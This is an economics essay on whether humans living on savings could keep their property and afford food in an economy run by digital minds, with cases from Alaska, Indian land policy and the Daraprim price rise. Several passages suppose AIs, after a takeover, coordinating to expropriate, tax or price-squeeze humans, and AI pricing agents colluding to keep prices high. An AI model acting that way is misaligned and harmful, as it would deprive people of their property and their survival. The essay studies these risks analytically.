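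Competition could also keep AIs from acting on their concern for humans. Greenblatt lists an industrial race between AIs as one case in which a slight motivation to spare humans fails, and Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason for humans to die after a takeover. A civilization loses almost nothing from a month's delay if everyone waits. But if wealth doubles every month, an AI that waits alone ends up half as rich as its rivals. Similarly, competition between bakers keeps bread cheap but makes it hard for any one of them to sell it below cost out of kindness.

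### Who has to act

A human who owns a farm differs from the stranger who asks Arnault for $77. Arnault won't send the stranger money, but he is also unlikely to break into the stranger's house to steal $77. One commenter on the essay similarly argued that humans would be asking to keep something they already have, which is easier to grant than a random wish. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, added that the United States could easily invade Costa Rica but doesn't, because it would lose more than it gained. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that an AI with advanced enough technology could kill humans with almost no effort, in which case even the tiny gain would be reason enough. But while courts and property rights still work, anyone who wants the farm has to buy it or go to some trouble to take it.

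But legal title doesn't cover everything humans need. A farmer's deed to a field doesn't include the sunlight on its way there, and a shareholder has no right to buy bread next year at this year's price. Ordinary demand from richer buyers can raise the price of food beyond what poorer people can pay, as happened with rice in Bengal in 1943.

Indifference alone wouldn't stop shops from selling to humans who could pay. Although eight trillion dollars a year is trivial to the digital majority, it is a huge sum to the firms that earn it, and they would want to keep their customers alive. The argument from smallness therefore applies best to decisions the majority makes together, such as taxes and land laws.

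In those decisions, small stakes weaken the motive to protect humans as much as the motive to take from them. Suppose a parliament of digital minds reserves enough farmland to feed eight billion humans, and releasing it to data centers would bring each digital mind a few dollars a year. If the law stays in force by default, hardly any members will bother to repeal it, and humans keep eating. But if it expires every December unless parliament renews it, hardly any will bother to renew it, and humans lose the land on January 1. A data center company with a lot to gain would lobby in both cases, but to defeat the expiring law, it would only have to keep parliament busy with something else until the end of the year.

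## Why forty-nine US states do not take Alaska's wealth

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi gives a rough estimate of $1 trillion for everything in Alaska that the federal government doesn't own. If the other forty-nine states took it and divided it among their residents, each person would get about $3,000. They could make this legal, since thirty-eight states are enough to ratify a constitutional amendment, and they could easily defeat Alaska in a war. Assadi thinks they don't do it partly because other Americans care about Alaskans. He thinks a bigger reason is that anyone who watched Alaskans lose everything would worry about being next, and would have less reason to work or invest.

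Assadi expects the same worry to restrain a digital majority, whose members would also own property. A parliament of digital minds with only a few dollars each at stake might not bother to protect humans out of kindness, but if Assadi is right, it would have a selfish reason to do so.

Assadi describes secure property as a *focal point* in a coordination game. In such a game, each player does best by following the same rule as the others, as drivers do when they keep to one side of the road. A focal point is the rule that everyone expects everyone else to choose. People understand the rule that every owner keeps what they legally acquired. If the rule becomes "every owner except Alaskans", nobody knows who the next exception will be. The argument doesn't require affection, equal military strength or an instinct for ownership. Assadi points out that hunter-gatherers expect a good hunter to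 share his kill, and may ridicule, shun or even murder one who refuses. If humans learned to respect property without such an instinct, AIs could too.

Even a weak fear would be enough. In the reference economy, taking everything humans have would raise a digital mind's income by 0.1%. The mind would end up worse off if doing so raised its own risk of losing everything by more than one in a thousand, or if investors' nervousness reduced output by more than 0.1%. The small size of human wealth therefore helps humans here, although it did not make Yudkowsky's billionaire generous.

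### Russia after the revolution

Assadi's main evidence comes from Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921. Under a policy called War Communism, the Bolsheviks nationalized industry without compensation, seized farm produce from peasants and eliminated private trade. Lenin expected to lead the greatest state in the world within half a year. In the AXRP interview, Assadi says that industrial output instead fell by 80%, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40%, while Moscow and Petrograd (now St. Petersburg) lost almost 60% of their population. Lenin allowed private trade again in 1921.

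Civil war, a foreign blockade and the damage from World War I contributed to the collapse, so the figures don't measure the effect of expropriation alone. The Bolsheviks also took from people whose work the country needed. A peasant who expects soldiers to take his surplus grain will sow less next spring, but a human who lives on dividends has no work to cut back. Taking that human's wealth would therefore reduce output only if working AIs came to fear losing theirs too.

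Japan's land reform after World War II is a closer match. Under American occupation, the government forced absentee landlords to sell their farmland at fixed prices that inflation soon made almost worthless, then resold it to the tenants who farmed it. Japan went on to have one of the world's fastest-growing economies for two decades. The government had singled out people who owned land without working it, and taking their land didn't ruin the country.

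### Drawing a line around idle owners

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objected in the interview that AIs could keep property rights for everyone who does something useful and cut out humans, who don't. On his view, these rights are valuable because they get useful agents to do useful things, and an AI with a job could watch humans lose them without feeling threatened.

Assadi answers that the job won't last. He imagines three kinds of AI, called A, B and C, from least to most able. The A AIs may earn wages now, but newer AIs will eventually make them as useless as humans, and they will have savings to lose. They would then regret having helped set the precedent that useless owners can lose everything. The C AIs might never face this risk. But if they took human property, the weaker AIs might demand higher wages, go on strike or even destroy their own data centers before anyone could seize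 them.

Humans could have obsolete AIs as allies only if AI progress continues after humans become obsolete and old AIs can't keep up through upgrades. Assadi asks why humans couldn't have upgrades too, if AIs can. Filan thinks AIs would probably be easier to upgrade, because engineers could design them for it. In that case few AIs would become obsolete, and humans would have few allies.

Even agents who understand the argument may not act on it. Filan notes that people kill pigs, although future AIs might treat humans the same way, and that most people who work on AI risk still aren't vegetarians. Assadi replies that pigs don't respect anyone's right to life in return, and that most people have never thought about the precedent, whereas AIs will know that better AIs are coming. He also says that perhaps he should go back to being vegetarian.

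AIs could decide whose property to respect on some basis other than usefulness. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, expects that if humans didn't lose their wealth fast enough in other ways, AIs would at some point coordinate to take it while still respecting one another's property. He says this has commonly happened to groups with a lot of wealth and little power. Even the most obsolete AI would be reassured if AIs took property only from humans, because it can't turn into a human. However, Mowshowitz's pattern fits the years when humans still own a large share of everything better than it fits the reference economy, where taking all human wealth brings each digital mind $10 a year.

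Assadi thinks such a line is unlikely to form if many kinds of AI spend decades working in organizations alongside humans. Amazon uses contracts and software that a man selling ice cream on the beach may never understand, but it doesn't take his ice cream, and the same law protects both. He is less hopeful about a powerful society of AIs that suddenly encounters humans from outside. His argument also fails if a single AI improves itself so quickly that it doesn't need anyone's cooperation. He puts the chance of an explosion of software progress that could produce such an AI at 5–10%.

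One breach might also make the next one easier. Filan supposes that each AI has a 0.5% chance of taking something from humans. This is a repeated small risk like Caplan's in the em economy, except that after the first theft the other AIs have less reason to hold back. Assadi finds this "somewhat concerning" and suggests that AIs might police each other, as the United States should have policed the settlers who invaded Cherokee land. Filan answers that the United States would have found it hard to police its own president, Andrew Jackson.

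### Protection that depends on trade

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also propose property rights for AIs, but they expect trade rather than fear to keep the peace. Their model starts as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which humans and AIs each do best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Giving AIs the right to make contracts changes this, because each trade leaves both sides slightly richer and a side that destroys its trading partner gives up all future trades. In their numerical example, the two sides together have at most 6,000 units of value without contracts and 10,000 with contracts.

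Humans must therefore always have something to sell. Selling land and other resources works only until the AIs have bought what they want, so in the long run Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on human labor. Whether AIs would pay for that labor depends on what they are short of. Suppose an AI wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of computer chips, it may gain by hiring a human to look after its servers, because humans don't run on chips. If it is short of energy, every human worker uses up energy it needs, so it would do better to seize the power supply and let humans "starve in the dark".

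Salib and Goldstein reason about taxes in a similar way. Although foreign companies and immigrants often have no vote, few governments tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless, because such a tax would destroy the benefits of doing business with them. The humans in the reference economy do no work, so a digital parliament would lose little by taxing them, and under Salib and Goldstein's model they have hardly any protection. Assadi addresses exactly this case.

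Trade among other parties could still indirectly protect humans who don't work. Salib and Goldstein quote a history of the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of merchants from families of converted Jews. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants in general, because they couldn't collect a debt once the Inquisition had imprisoned the debtor. A digital mind that had lent money to humans would have a similar reason to object if other minds ruined those humans, even if it had no fear of being ruined next.

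### Whether anyone would fear a high price

Assadi's argument is about total expropriation. In the interview, he accepts that taking part of a group's property can be economically rational. In a price squeeze, humans keep all their deeds and shares, so other owners might not fear for their own property.

A firm that charges humans ten times what food costs to supply relies on the rule that owners keep what is theirs, because an owner may refuse to sell below any price it likes. A landlord who ends a farmer's lease to make room for a data center relies on the same rule. Digital minds that wanted to protect property in general might even oppose a cap on food prices, since it would limit what sellers can do with their goods. They would object to a markup mainly if they expected to pay one themselves, and a single firm that kept the whole gain would have little reason to care about the example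 it set.

The other states already raise prices in Alaska through the Jones Act of 1920, which allows only American-built ships with American owners and crews to carry goods between US ports. The law applies to every state, but it raises costs more in Alaska, which gets most of its food by sea. Alaskans voted in 1984 to make their governor lobby for its repeal, but it is still in force. Investors in other states don't see the law as a sign that Congress will seize their property.

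A uniform tax could do far more damage. Suppose that feeding and housing one human takes half an acre, and that the ten trillion digital minds together use as much land as the eight billion humans, which is 4 billion acres. Parliament taxes every acre at $20,000 a year and shares the revenue equally among all minds, including humans. Farms earn far less than $20,000 an acre, so they have to pass the tax on to the people who eat their crops. Each human pays $10,000 and gets $16 back, while the average digital mind pays $8 and gets the same $16. The average human loses about 80% of their income, even though the tax per acre and the payment per mind are the same for everyone.

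A version of this question came up in an online exchange with Roko Mijic, who writes about AI and had argued that machines would keep humans in comfortable retirement to strengthen the machines' own property rights. A commenter asked what would happen if the AIs were "radical Georgists". Henry George, a nineteenth-century American economist, wanted the government to tax away the rental value of land but leave buildings and wages untaxed. The commenter's apartment could hold several hundred server racks, so under such a tax its owner would owe what a data center would pay for the space. Human owners who stay put already forgo that rent, but the tax would make them pay that amount, and they could lose the apartment if they didn't.

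The commenter also imagined a tax on atoms. Digital minds could lower their bill by moving to smaller hardware, but an adult human contains about 13 kilograms of carbon and can't reduce that by much.

Mijic answered that humans could buy index funds or gold, whose value would rise with the economy, while land taxes would ideally rise more slowly. This works only if taxes rise more slowly than income from those assets. Suppose a human's income starts at $12,500 and doubles every ten years, and the tax starts at $1,000. The tax would equal the whole income after 146 years if it doubled every eight years, and after 36 years if it doubled every five.

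Mijic also answered that anyone who used taxes this way would have to fear that others would "play the same trick on them". That may be true of an energy tax, which would also hurt obsolete AIs on inefficient hardware. But in the example above, a human uses 1,250 times as much land as the average digital mind. AIs that needed unusually large amounts of land would have reason to oppose a land tax, but the rest could vote for it without expecting ever to need that much land themselves.

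Like Hanson, the commenter compared humans to retirees, whose property young people could take by passing a law. But the commenter thought that only one of the reasons young people don't do this, the difficulty of organizing, might also hold AIs back, and not for long if they were much smarter than humans. A tax requires even less organizing than a seizure, because parliaments already vote on taxes every year.

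Mijic also mentioned that Americans let the Amish live as they like. Congress has exempted many of them from Social Security taxes. But a majority can respect a group's rights and still outbid it for farmland. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, nobody has interfered with the property rights of the Amish, but expensive land has pushed many Amish families into other work or out of the county.

### Jefferson's cheap goods

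A strong majority in the United States has wanted land from much weaker groups before. Thomas Jefferson's private 1803 letter to the governor of the Indiana Territory, *President Thomas Jefferson to William Henry Harrison*, discusses how to obtain land from American Indians mostly without fighting. Jefferson noted that game was becoming scarce and that Indians who took up farming would need far less land. He expected them to find their forests useless and trade them for farm supplies and other necessities.

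To speed this up, government trading houses would sell goods at cost, driving out private traders, who needed a profit. Jefferson would be glad to see influential Indians buy on credit, because when their debts grew beyond what they could pay, they became "willing to lop them off by a cession of lands".

Under this plan, the government sold goods without a markup, charged less than its competitors, and expected to gain through debt. In 1805 the Choctaw gave up about four million acres for $50,500 and a small yearly payment in goods, and $48,000 of the money went mainly to pay their debts to traders. They couldn't look for a better offer, because since 1790 federal law had barred Indians from selling land except through a treaty with the United States. Humans in a digital economy could lose property in the same way while food stayed cheap, if they borrowed against their assets and then had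 only one possible buyer.

Assadi calls Jefferson's approach a "semi-coerced sale", which he considers economically rational but doesn't defend as just. The coercion is plain in the letter, where Jefferson thought Indians must see that Americans had only to "shut our hand to crush them" and planned to seize the whole country of any tribe that went to war.

### Jackson's removals

The Cherokees did most of what Jefferson wanted. They took up modern farming and set up a government similar to the American one, but settlers kept moving onto their land in Georgia. Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830. By 1839 soldiers had driven most of the Cherokees to what is now Oklahoma, and thousands had died.

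Assadi blames Indian removal on Jackson's racist ideology and the government's inability to keep settlers out. He argues that removal didn't even serve American interests, because other tribes learned not to trust American offers, which made later wars worse. The Seminoles, for example, resisted removal from Florida for seven years. The war cost the government at least $30 million, about twice its total spending in 1830.

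But Assadi's argument requires settlers and investors, not just other tribes, to have feared that they might be next, and their behavior suggests that they didn't. Sales of federal land reached a record $25 million in 1836, and included land in Alabama and Mississippi that Indians had only just given up. The buyers trusted the deeds of a government that had recently broken its promises to the previous owners. They could clearly distinguish themselves from Indians, and digital minds could distinguish themselves from humans just as clearly.

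Assadi notes that rational expropriations often involve groups that don't share a legal system, and he hopes that humans and AIs will share one from the start. But the Cherokees were already partly inside the American legal system. They had treaties with the federal government, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. Andrew Jackson's government obtained a removal treaty anyway, and the army enforced it under his successor, Martin Van Buren.

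### Allotment and the property tax

Later in the century, Congress brought Indian owners much further into American property law, and they lost most of their remaining land. OSPI (2023), Washington State's education office, explains that under the Dawes Act of 1887, the president could divide a reservation into individual holdings without the tribe's consent. The head of a family typically received 160 acres. The government held each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner couldn't sell it and owed no property tax. Land left over after each member had a plot counted as "surplus", which the government could buy and open to settlers.

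The Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History* puts Indian land at 138 million acres in 1887 and 48 million in 1934, when allotment ended, a loss of 90 million acres, or 65%. The National Library of Medicine's *1887* puts the loss at more than 86 million acres. About 60 million of the lost acres were surplus land, according to the Native Land Information System's *The General Allotment Act of 1887 Crippled Native Agriculture for Generations*. Ordinary sales, fraud, tax auctions and all other causes therefore account for roughly 26 to 30 million acres, though it isn't clear how many of those were lost to unpaid taxes.

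So the largest loss came from a rule about how much land Indians needed. The Indian Land Tenure Foundation adds that on many reservations, the land classed as surplus was the most productive. The Dawes Act provided for negotiating its sale with the tribes, but in 1903 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could dispose of tribal land without the tribes' consent. Many Indians couldn't vote for Congress, which didn't make all of them citizens until 1924. A digital parliament could similarly decide that half an acre per human was generous and release the rest of the land to data centers.

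The tax auctions came later, after the trust on a plot ended and its owner began to owe state and local property taxes. Many owners had never had the money for equipment, cattle and seeds, so their land earned nothing. The lawyer Stephen Pevar says in a HowStuffWorks article that white buyers were "literally waiting in line" for plots to go into forfeiture. From 1906 the secretary of the interior could also end the trust early by declaring an owner competent, which opened the land to taxation, as Project 1492 explains.

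Suppose a plot was worth $4,000 and the tax was 1%. A neighbor with a crop to sell could easily pay the $40, but an owner with no cash could lose the whole plot, even though both faced the same rate.

White farmers had no reason to see these auctions as an attack on property, since they paid property tax too. When low crop prices left many of them unable to pay in the early 1930s, some state legislatures waived penalties or postponed tax sales. Those farmers could vote, and their legislators could see that the farmers would need the same help again.

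Many supporters of allotment hoped to protect Indians from further land losses, while others hoped to speed those losses up, according to a history on the e-book platform Perlego. A digital majority could be just as divided in its reasons for supporting a land tax, and humans would owe the same amount either way.

Humans in the reference economy would at least be better prepared than most Indian landowners were, because they own shares as well as land and could sell the shares to pay the tax. If parliament doubled the earlier tax to $40,000 an acre, a human with $250,000 invested at 5% could pay the tax on half an acre and buy other necessities for about eighteen years.

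## Daraprim: one firm raises the price of a drug that few people need

Congress took most of the land that Indians lost under allotment, and a digital majority would also need a parliament before it could tax humans off their farms. A firm can raise a price without a vote. In August 2015 Turing Pharmaceuticals, a small company founded by the former hedge fund manager Martin Shkreli, did so with a pill called Daraprim. (Turing later renamed itself Vyera, the name in most court documents.)

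Daraprim treats toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection that people usually catch from undercooked meat or cat feces. A healthy immune system controls the parasite, but in people with HIV, cancer or a transplanted organ it can reach the brain. Patients with the brain infection could die within 12 to 24 hours, according to Godfrey and Papagiannopoulos's *Federal Trade Commission v. Martin Shkreli* (2022). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, later sued Turing. According to its *Redacted Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2020), fewer than 7,000 US cases a year needed treatment between 2003 and 2012, and the number was falling.

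The drug dates from 1953 and lost its patent long ago. GlaxoSmithKline charged about $1 a tablet in 2010, when it sold the US rights. The next owners gradually raised the price to $13.50, and Impax Laboratories raised it to $17.50 in June 2015. Impax considered a larger increase but feared a backlash from the AIDS community. Two months later Turing bought the rights for $55 million, and the day after the deal closed it raised the price to $750. (News reports often compare $750 with $13.50, which was the price until June.)

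A typical course of treatment takes 56 to 115 tablets, so its list price rose from $1,000–$2,000 to $42,000–$87,000. Some patients have to keep taking the drug for months or years.

### Why one firm bothered

Impax had been earning $5 million a year or less from Daraprim. The FTC says Turing planned to make it a $500 million drug. The drug fell far short of that, partly because many buyers got discounts. Godfrey and Papagiannopoulos put the average price after discounts at $228 to $305 a tablet between 2016 and 2019. Buyers purchased almost 300,000 tablets in the year after the increase, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Vyera Pharmaceuticals, LLC et al* (2021), a ruling on expert evidence. These figures suggest sales of roughly $70 million to $90 million a year.

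The US economy produced nearly $19 trillion in 2016, so Americans spent about four millionths of their income on Daraprim, or 25 cents each. In the reference economy, a tenfold rise in the price of necessities moves 720 millionths of all income. Daraprim's share was more than a hundred times smaller, yet one firm still bothered to raise the drug's price.

Turing's managers compared the money with the $55 million they had paid, and had no reason to compare it with national income. In an email that Fortune (2021) quotes, Shkreli wrote that he expected "a very handsome investment". The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake usually organize more easily than large groups whose members each have a little. Few Americans would write to Congress to save 25 cents, while Turing had more than 50 employees whose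 jobs depended on the drug.

The reference economy has the same imbalance, because the gain would be $72 trillion a year for a lone supplier of necessities but only $7.20 each if shared among all digital minds. The supplier wouldn't need to campaign for a higher price, since a seller may set its own price unless somebody stops it. If a digital parliament ignored the matter, the firm would decide. The firm could also afford to buy support, since half of its gain would pay every digital mind $3.60 a year to leave it alone.

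Doctors, patients' groups and Congress protested the price of Daraprim within weeks, though Shkreli had predicted that "nobody will notice". Most of the protesters would never need the drug, but many could imagine needing a drug that only one company sold. Digital minds would have no similar worry about the price of bread. The protests also achieved little by themselves, since the average price was still at least $228 a tablet in the following years.

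### How high a lone seller can go

The rule for the most profitable price, (p − c)/p = 1/ε, comes from comparing what a seller gains and loses by charging slightly more. If it raises the price by 1%, it earns an extra 1% of p on every unit it still sells. It also loses ε% of its sales, each of which would have brought in a profit of p − c. It should keep raising the price until the two are equal:

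ε(p − c) = p

If ε is below 1, the rule has no solution, because its two sides could be equal only if p − c were larger than p, which is impossible.

The elasticity of demand for Daraprim seems to have been far below that threshold. At $13.50 a tablet, sales of $5 million would mean about 370,000 tablets a year. The number of tablets sold therefore fell by about a fifth while the average price rose at least seventeenfold, which implies an elasticity of about 0.07, below even the 0.12 for housing. This estimate is rough, partly because earlier buyers may have had discounts and the number of patients was falling anyway. Hospitals, insurers and government programs paid much of the bill, so many patients had no reason to buy less.

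With an elasticity that low, Turing could probably have charged more than $750 and still gained, at least for a while. It may have held back for fear of Congress or insurers, as Impax had for fear of AIDS campaigners. Without such a restraint, a seller raises the price until buyers run out of money, find a substitute or get an offer from a rival.

Turing's lawyers argued that doctors had substitutes, including a common antibiotic combination and versions of the drug that pharmacies mixed to order. An expert for the FTC and the states disagreed that doctors could readily switch. The obvious substitute for bought food is a garden. A human with enough land, water and sunlight won't pay a shop much more for potatoes than it costs to grow them at home, so a lone food seller would have the least power over humans who own farmland and the most over those who own only shares.

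A price rise does more harm when it ends only because people run out of money. In the reference economy, everyone could survive at $12,500 a year if incomes were equal. Suppose instead that half of all humans have $2,000 a year and the other half have $23,000, which leaves the average unchanged. One firm sells all necessities, which cost it $1,000 per human.

| What the seller charges | Humans who can buy | Yearly profit |
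|---|---|---|
| $2,000 to everyone | 8 billion | $8 trillion |
| $23,000 to everyone | 4 billion | $88 trillion |
| Each human's whole income | 8 billion | $92 trillion |

If the firm has to charge everyone the same price, it makes eleven times as much by letting half of humanity starve. It makes even more by charging each human all they can pay, which keeps everyone alive but leaves them with nothing. To do this, the firm has to know what each customer can pay and stop poor customers from reselling to rich ones. Turing already charged some buyers much less than others, and its contracts barred hospitals from reselling the drug.

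The table counts only income, but a starving human would also sell shares and houses. A human with $250,000 invested at 5% earns $12,500 a year, but could pay $92,000 a year for three years by using up the investment. A seller who expected to keep its monopoly forever would have less reason to hurry, because it could collect the income every year. One who expected a rival in three years would want everything before then, so the prospect of competition can make a temporary monopolist more dangerous.

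### Keeping rivals out

Turing's former general counsel testified that the company wanted to block generic versions of Daraprim for at least three years. A generic contains the same active ingredient as the original and usually costs much less. To sell one in the United States, a company has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the generic delivers the same amount of the drug into the blood in the same time. The tests require at least 500 to 1,000 tablets of the original, or five to ten bottles.

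So Turing made the bottles hard to get. It let its distributors sell only a few at a time, and only to approved types of customer. One generic company had bought nine bottles from a New Jersey pharmacy in 2013, for $1,150 each, and received them the next day. When it needed six more in 2018, the FTC says, it searched for a year, paid between $110,000 and $125,000 a bottle and still couldn't get enough. Godfrey and Papagiannopoulos recount that when five bottles sold to a pharmacy seemed likely to reach a competitor, Kevin Mulleady, then Turing's chief executive, met the pharmacy's owner in a parking lot and bought them back for twice what the pharmacy had paid.

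Turing also sought control of the drug's active ingredient. In 2017 it signed an exclusive contract with the only manufacturer whose product the FDA had approved for Daraprim. It then promised a second manufacturer $1 million plus royalties of at least $3 million, but never received any of the ingredient. Finally, it paid two distributors to stop selling their sales data, so that other companies would underestimate the market. Published sales figures fell so low that the FDA asked whether the drug was in shortage.

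The first generic reached the market in March 2020, four and a half years after the price rise. In January 2022 Judge Denise Cote ruled that Turing's contracts had illegally delayed one generic by thirty months and another by twenty-four. She didn't think the missing sales data had delayed either one. She banned Shkreli from the drug industry for life and ordered him to give up $64.6 million in profits, less whatever the other defendants paid. The company had already agreed to pay up to $40 million. An appeals court upheld the ban and the payment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Shkreli’s Ban From Pharma Industry Holds Up on Appeal* (2024).

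The $64.6 million covers only the profits Turing made after generics would otherwise have arrived, which the plaintiffs' expert dated to October 2018 at the earliest. By then Turing had charged high prices for three years. US competition law doesn't forbid a high price in itself, so the court could punish Turing for blocking rivals but not for charging $750. If digital courts applied the same law to everyone, the law would protect human buyers mainly by making it easier for other sellers to enter the market.

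In December 2019, Congress made it a little easier for generic companies to enter the market by giving them the right to sue for samples. That law covers many drugs, so it could help far more people than the few thousand who needed Daraprim. Similarly, humans would get more help from a law that also lowered prices for digital minds than from one about food alone.

### When a rival enters

A new seller has to spend money before it earns any, for example to build a factory or get a drug approved. It enters only if it expects to earn more than it spent. Today's price can be a poor guide to what it will earn, because its own arrival will lower the price.

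Suppose a generic costs $5 million to develop and the existing seller takes in $80 million a year. The FTC says the first generic typically costs 20% to 30% less than the original. If everyone's price falls by a quarter and a newcomer wins half the sales, it will take in $30 million a year, so a newcomer that expects this should enter. But if it expects the existing seller to cut the price to production cost as soon as it enters, it will never recover its $5 million, so it stays out and the price stays at $750. As long as potential rivals believe this threat, the existing seller doesn't need to pay for blocking contracts.

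One rival may not be enough to bring prices close to cost. Competition from several generics can lower a drug's price by 85% or more, but 85% off $750 still leaves a price of about $112.

In *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets* (1991), the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss studied how many sellers it takes for competition to lower prices. They counted the doctors, dentists, druggists, plumbers and tire dealers in 202 isolated towns, mostly in the western United States. They couldn't observe profits, so they estimated how many people a town needs to support one firm of a given kind, then two, and so on. Two druggists should need exactly twice as many people as one if the second doesn't affect prices, but more than twice as many if competition lowers prices, because each druggist then makes less from each customer and needs more customers to cover the rent.

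| Number of firms | Town size for that many druggists | People per druggist | Town size for that many plumbers | People per plumber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 530 | 530 | 1,430 | 1,430 |
| 2 | 2,120 | 1,060 | 3,020 | 1,510 |
| 3 | 5,040 | 1,680 | 4,530 | 1,510 |
| 4 | 7,670 | 1,918 | 6,200 | 1,550 |
| 5 | 9,390 | 1,878 | 7,470 | 1,494 |

The number of people per druggist doubled when a second one arrived, rose by more than half with the third, and then leveled off. Across the five trades, nearly all of the change came with the second and third firms, and once a town had three to five, another made little difference. For plumbers, even the second firm changed almost nothing. Either a lone plumber already had to charge a competitive price, perhaps because customers could do the work themselves, or two plumbers didn't try to undercut each other.

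The table flattens where competition stops getting tougher, but prices may still be above cost at that point. Bresnahan and Reiss also collected tire prices and found that they were higher in towns with three to five dealers than in cities.

### How many sellers humans could support

Humans in the reference economy spend $8 trillion a year on necessities, which is only 0.008% of total output but about 7% of everything the world produced in 2025. A supplier deciding whether to enter this market would compare its sales with its own costs, not with total output. Suppose competition leaves suppliers a margin of 10% of sales to cover their fixed costs. That is $800 billion a year, enough for eighty suppliers with annual fixed costs of $10 billion each. Even if each had fixed costs of $200 billion, the market could support four, about the number at which competition levelled off in the towns Bresnahan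 and Reiss studied. As long as the suppliers don't agree to keep prices high, this is a strong reason to expect necessities to be cheap.

The argument is weaker for water. A second water company would have to spend about as much on pipes as the first, and the two would share the same customers. Ships can carry grain to a market of eight billion people, but a water company in a town of five thousand can sell only to that town. Today many towns own their water company or regulate its prices. Humans would need to keep some arrangement like that even if they no longer controlled the government.

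Competition may also fail when few people need a product. If toxoplasmosis were as common worldwide as it was in the United States, it would affect about 180,000 of the eight billion humans each year. Treating them at $1,000 each would bring in $180 million, which might pay for two or three suppliers today. But fixed costs could rise as the economy grows, for example if factory sites became more expensive or regulators charged more for their time. At a fixed cost of $1 billion a year, no company could supply the drug at that price, and a lone supplier would have to charge at least $5,500 per patient to break even. Humans depend on thousands of such products, including insulin, vaccines and spare parts for water pumps, and each has its own market, so the total of $8 trillion doesn't guarantee competition in any of them.

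Someone might also control an input that every supplier needs. Turing had no patent, but its rivals needed an approved ingredient, samples and permission from the FDA. A digital firm that owned the only approved wheat seed, or persuaded an agency to process applications for human food last, could keep rivals out of a market of any size. It could spend trillions of dollars a year on this and still make a profit.

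Even without such obstacles, entry takes time. Digital competitors might design a farm and sign contracts within minutes, but wheat would still take months to ripen, and a human without food would die before the first harvest. A year's supply of stored food would cover the gap for less than $1,000 per human at the starting prices, but they would have to buy it before the squeeze began.

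## Price competition and collusion between AI sellers

Turing could charge $750 for a Daraprim tablet because nobody else sold the drug. Food for humans would probably have several sellers, since a market worth $8 trillion a year can support dozens. These sellers might undercut one another until the price is close to cost, or they might all keep it high. Economists have tested which of these happens when AI systems set the prices.

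### A one-dollar price cut

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described the standard model of price competition in 1883. Two firms sell identical goods, either could serve the whole market, and every customer buys from the cheaper one. Suppose two digital firms, North and South, can each supply a year's necessities for $1,000 per human, and every human can pay up to $12,500. If both charge $12,000, each serves half of humanity and makes a profit of $44 trillion. If North cuts its price to $11,999, it serves everyone and makes almost $88 trillion. South then sells nothing until it charges less than North.

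| Price both firms charge | Profit of each | Profit of a firm that charges $1 less |
|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | $44 trillion | $88 trillion |
| $2,000 | $4 trillion | $8 trillion |
| $1,010 | $40 billion | $72 billion |
| $1,002 | $8 billion | $8 billion |

Undercutting pays at every price above $1,002, so two sellers are enough to bring the price within two dollars of cost. Neither of them needs to care about humans. (The cost includes what both firms pay for scarce land and energy, which competition between them doesn't remove.)

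### When a high price can last

North and South would meet again the next day, though, and North might hesitate if it expected a price war. Suppose n equal sellers all charge the same high price and earn a total profit of Π in each period. Let δ be the *discount factor*, the value today of a dollar that arrives one period later. A seller who keeps to the high price forever earns, in today's money,

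Π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = Π / (n(1 − δ))

A seller who charges slightly less takes the whole Π once. If everyone then charges cost forever, it earns nothing more. Keeping to the high price is at least as good when Π / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ Π, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two sellers need a discount factor, the value today of a dollar received one period later, of at least 0.5 to keep a high price. Five need 0.8 and eighty need 0.9875. A period is the time rivals take to notice a price cut and respond. At an interest rate of 5%, a dollar next year is worth about 95 cents today, so up to 21 sellers could keep a high price if rivals took a year to respond. If rivals took a day, nearly 7,500 could.

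Digital sellers could respond to a rival's price cut within seconds, which makes the condition for sustaining collusion very easy to meet. Fast economic growth makes it harder to meet because sellers become less patient. If wealth doubled every month and interest rates kept pace, a dollar next month would be worth only 50 cents today, and about forty sellers could sustain collusion if they responded to price cuts daily.

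The condition also assumes that rivals notice every price cut. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which rivals notice a cut only with probability ρ. For two sellers of identical goods, collusion then requires a discount factor δ ≥ 1/(1 + ρ). If a rival has only a 10% chance of noticing, the minimum δ rises from 0.5 to 0.91. Public prices therefore help a cartel catch cheats as well as helping buyers find bargains, and a seller who wants to cheat has reason to offer its discounts privately.

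Copying could increase the number of sellers, because a newcomer can staff a whole company with copies of one trained AI system. But a thousand copies that work for the same owner count as one seller, so a large population of digital minds doesn't guarantee many competitors.

The condition shows that a high price can last, but so can a low one. Sellers who aren't allowed to negotiate have to settle on one by guessing what the others will do. That should be easier if they share model weights, the numbers that training produces, because they are then running the same model. In the extreme case, North knows that South will make the same decision. A price cut then wins no customers, because both firms cut at once and still split the market. North would prefer the high price even if it cared only about today's profit.

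### Programs that learn by trial and error

In 2020 the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed that simple programs could learn to keep prices high without communicating. The programs used *Q-learning*, which means they tried different prices and estimated the present and future profit from each. Two programs competed repeatedly in a simulated market. According to Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, they settled on prices above the competitive level. If one program cut its price, the other punished it with a low price of its own, and then both raised their prices again.

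This took a lot of training, which Calvano and colleagues considered finished only when a program's preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 periods in a row. Other economists have disputed what the programs learned. Lee cites work in which high prices appeared because the programs hadn't tried enough alternatives, so they may never have learned that undercutting was profitable.

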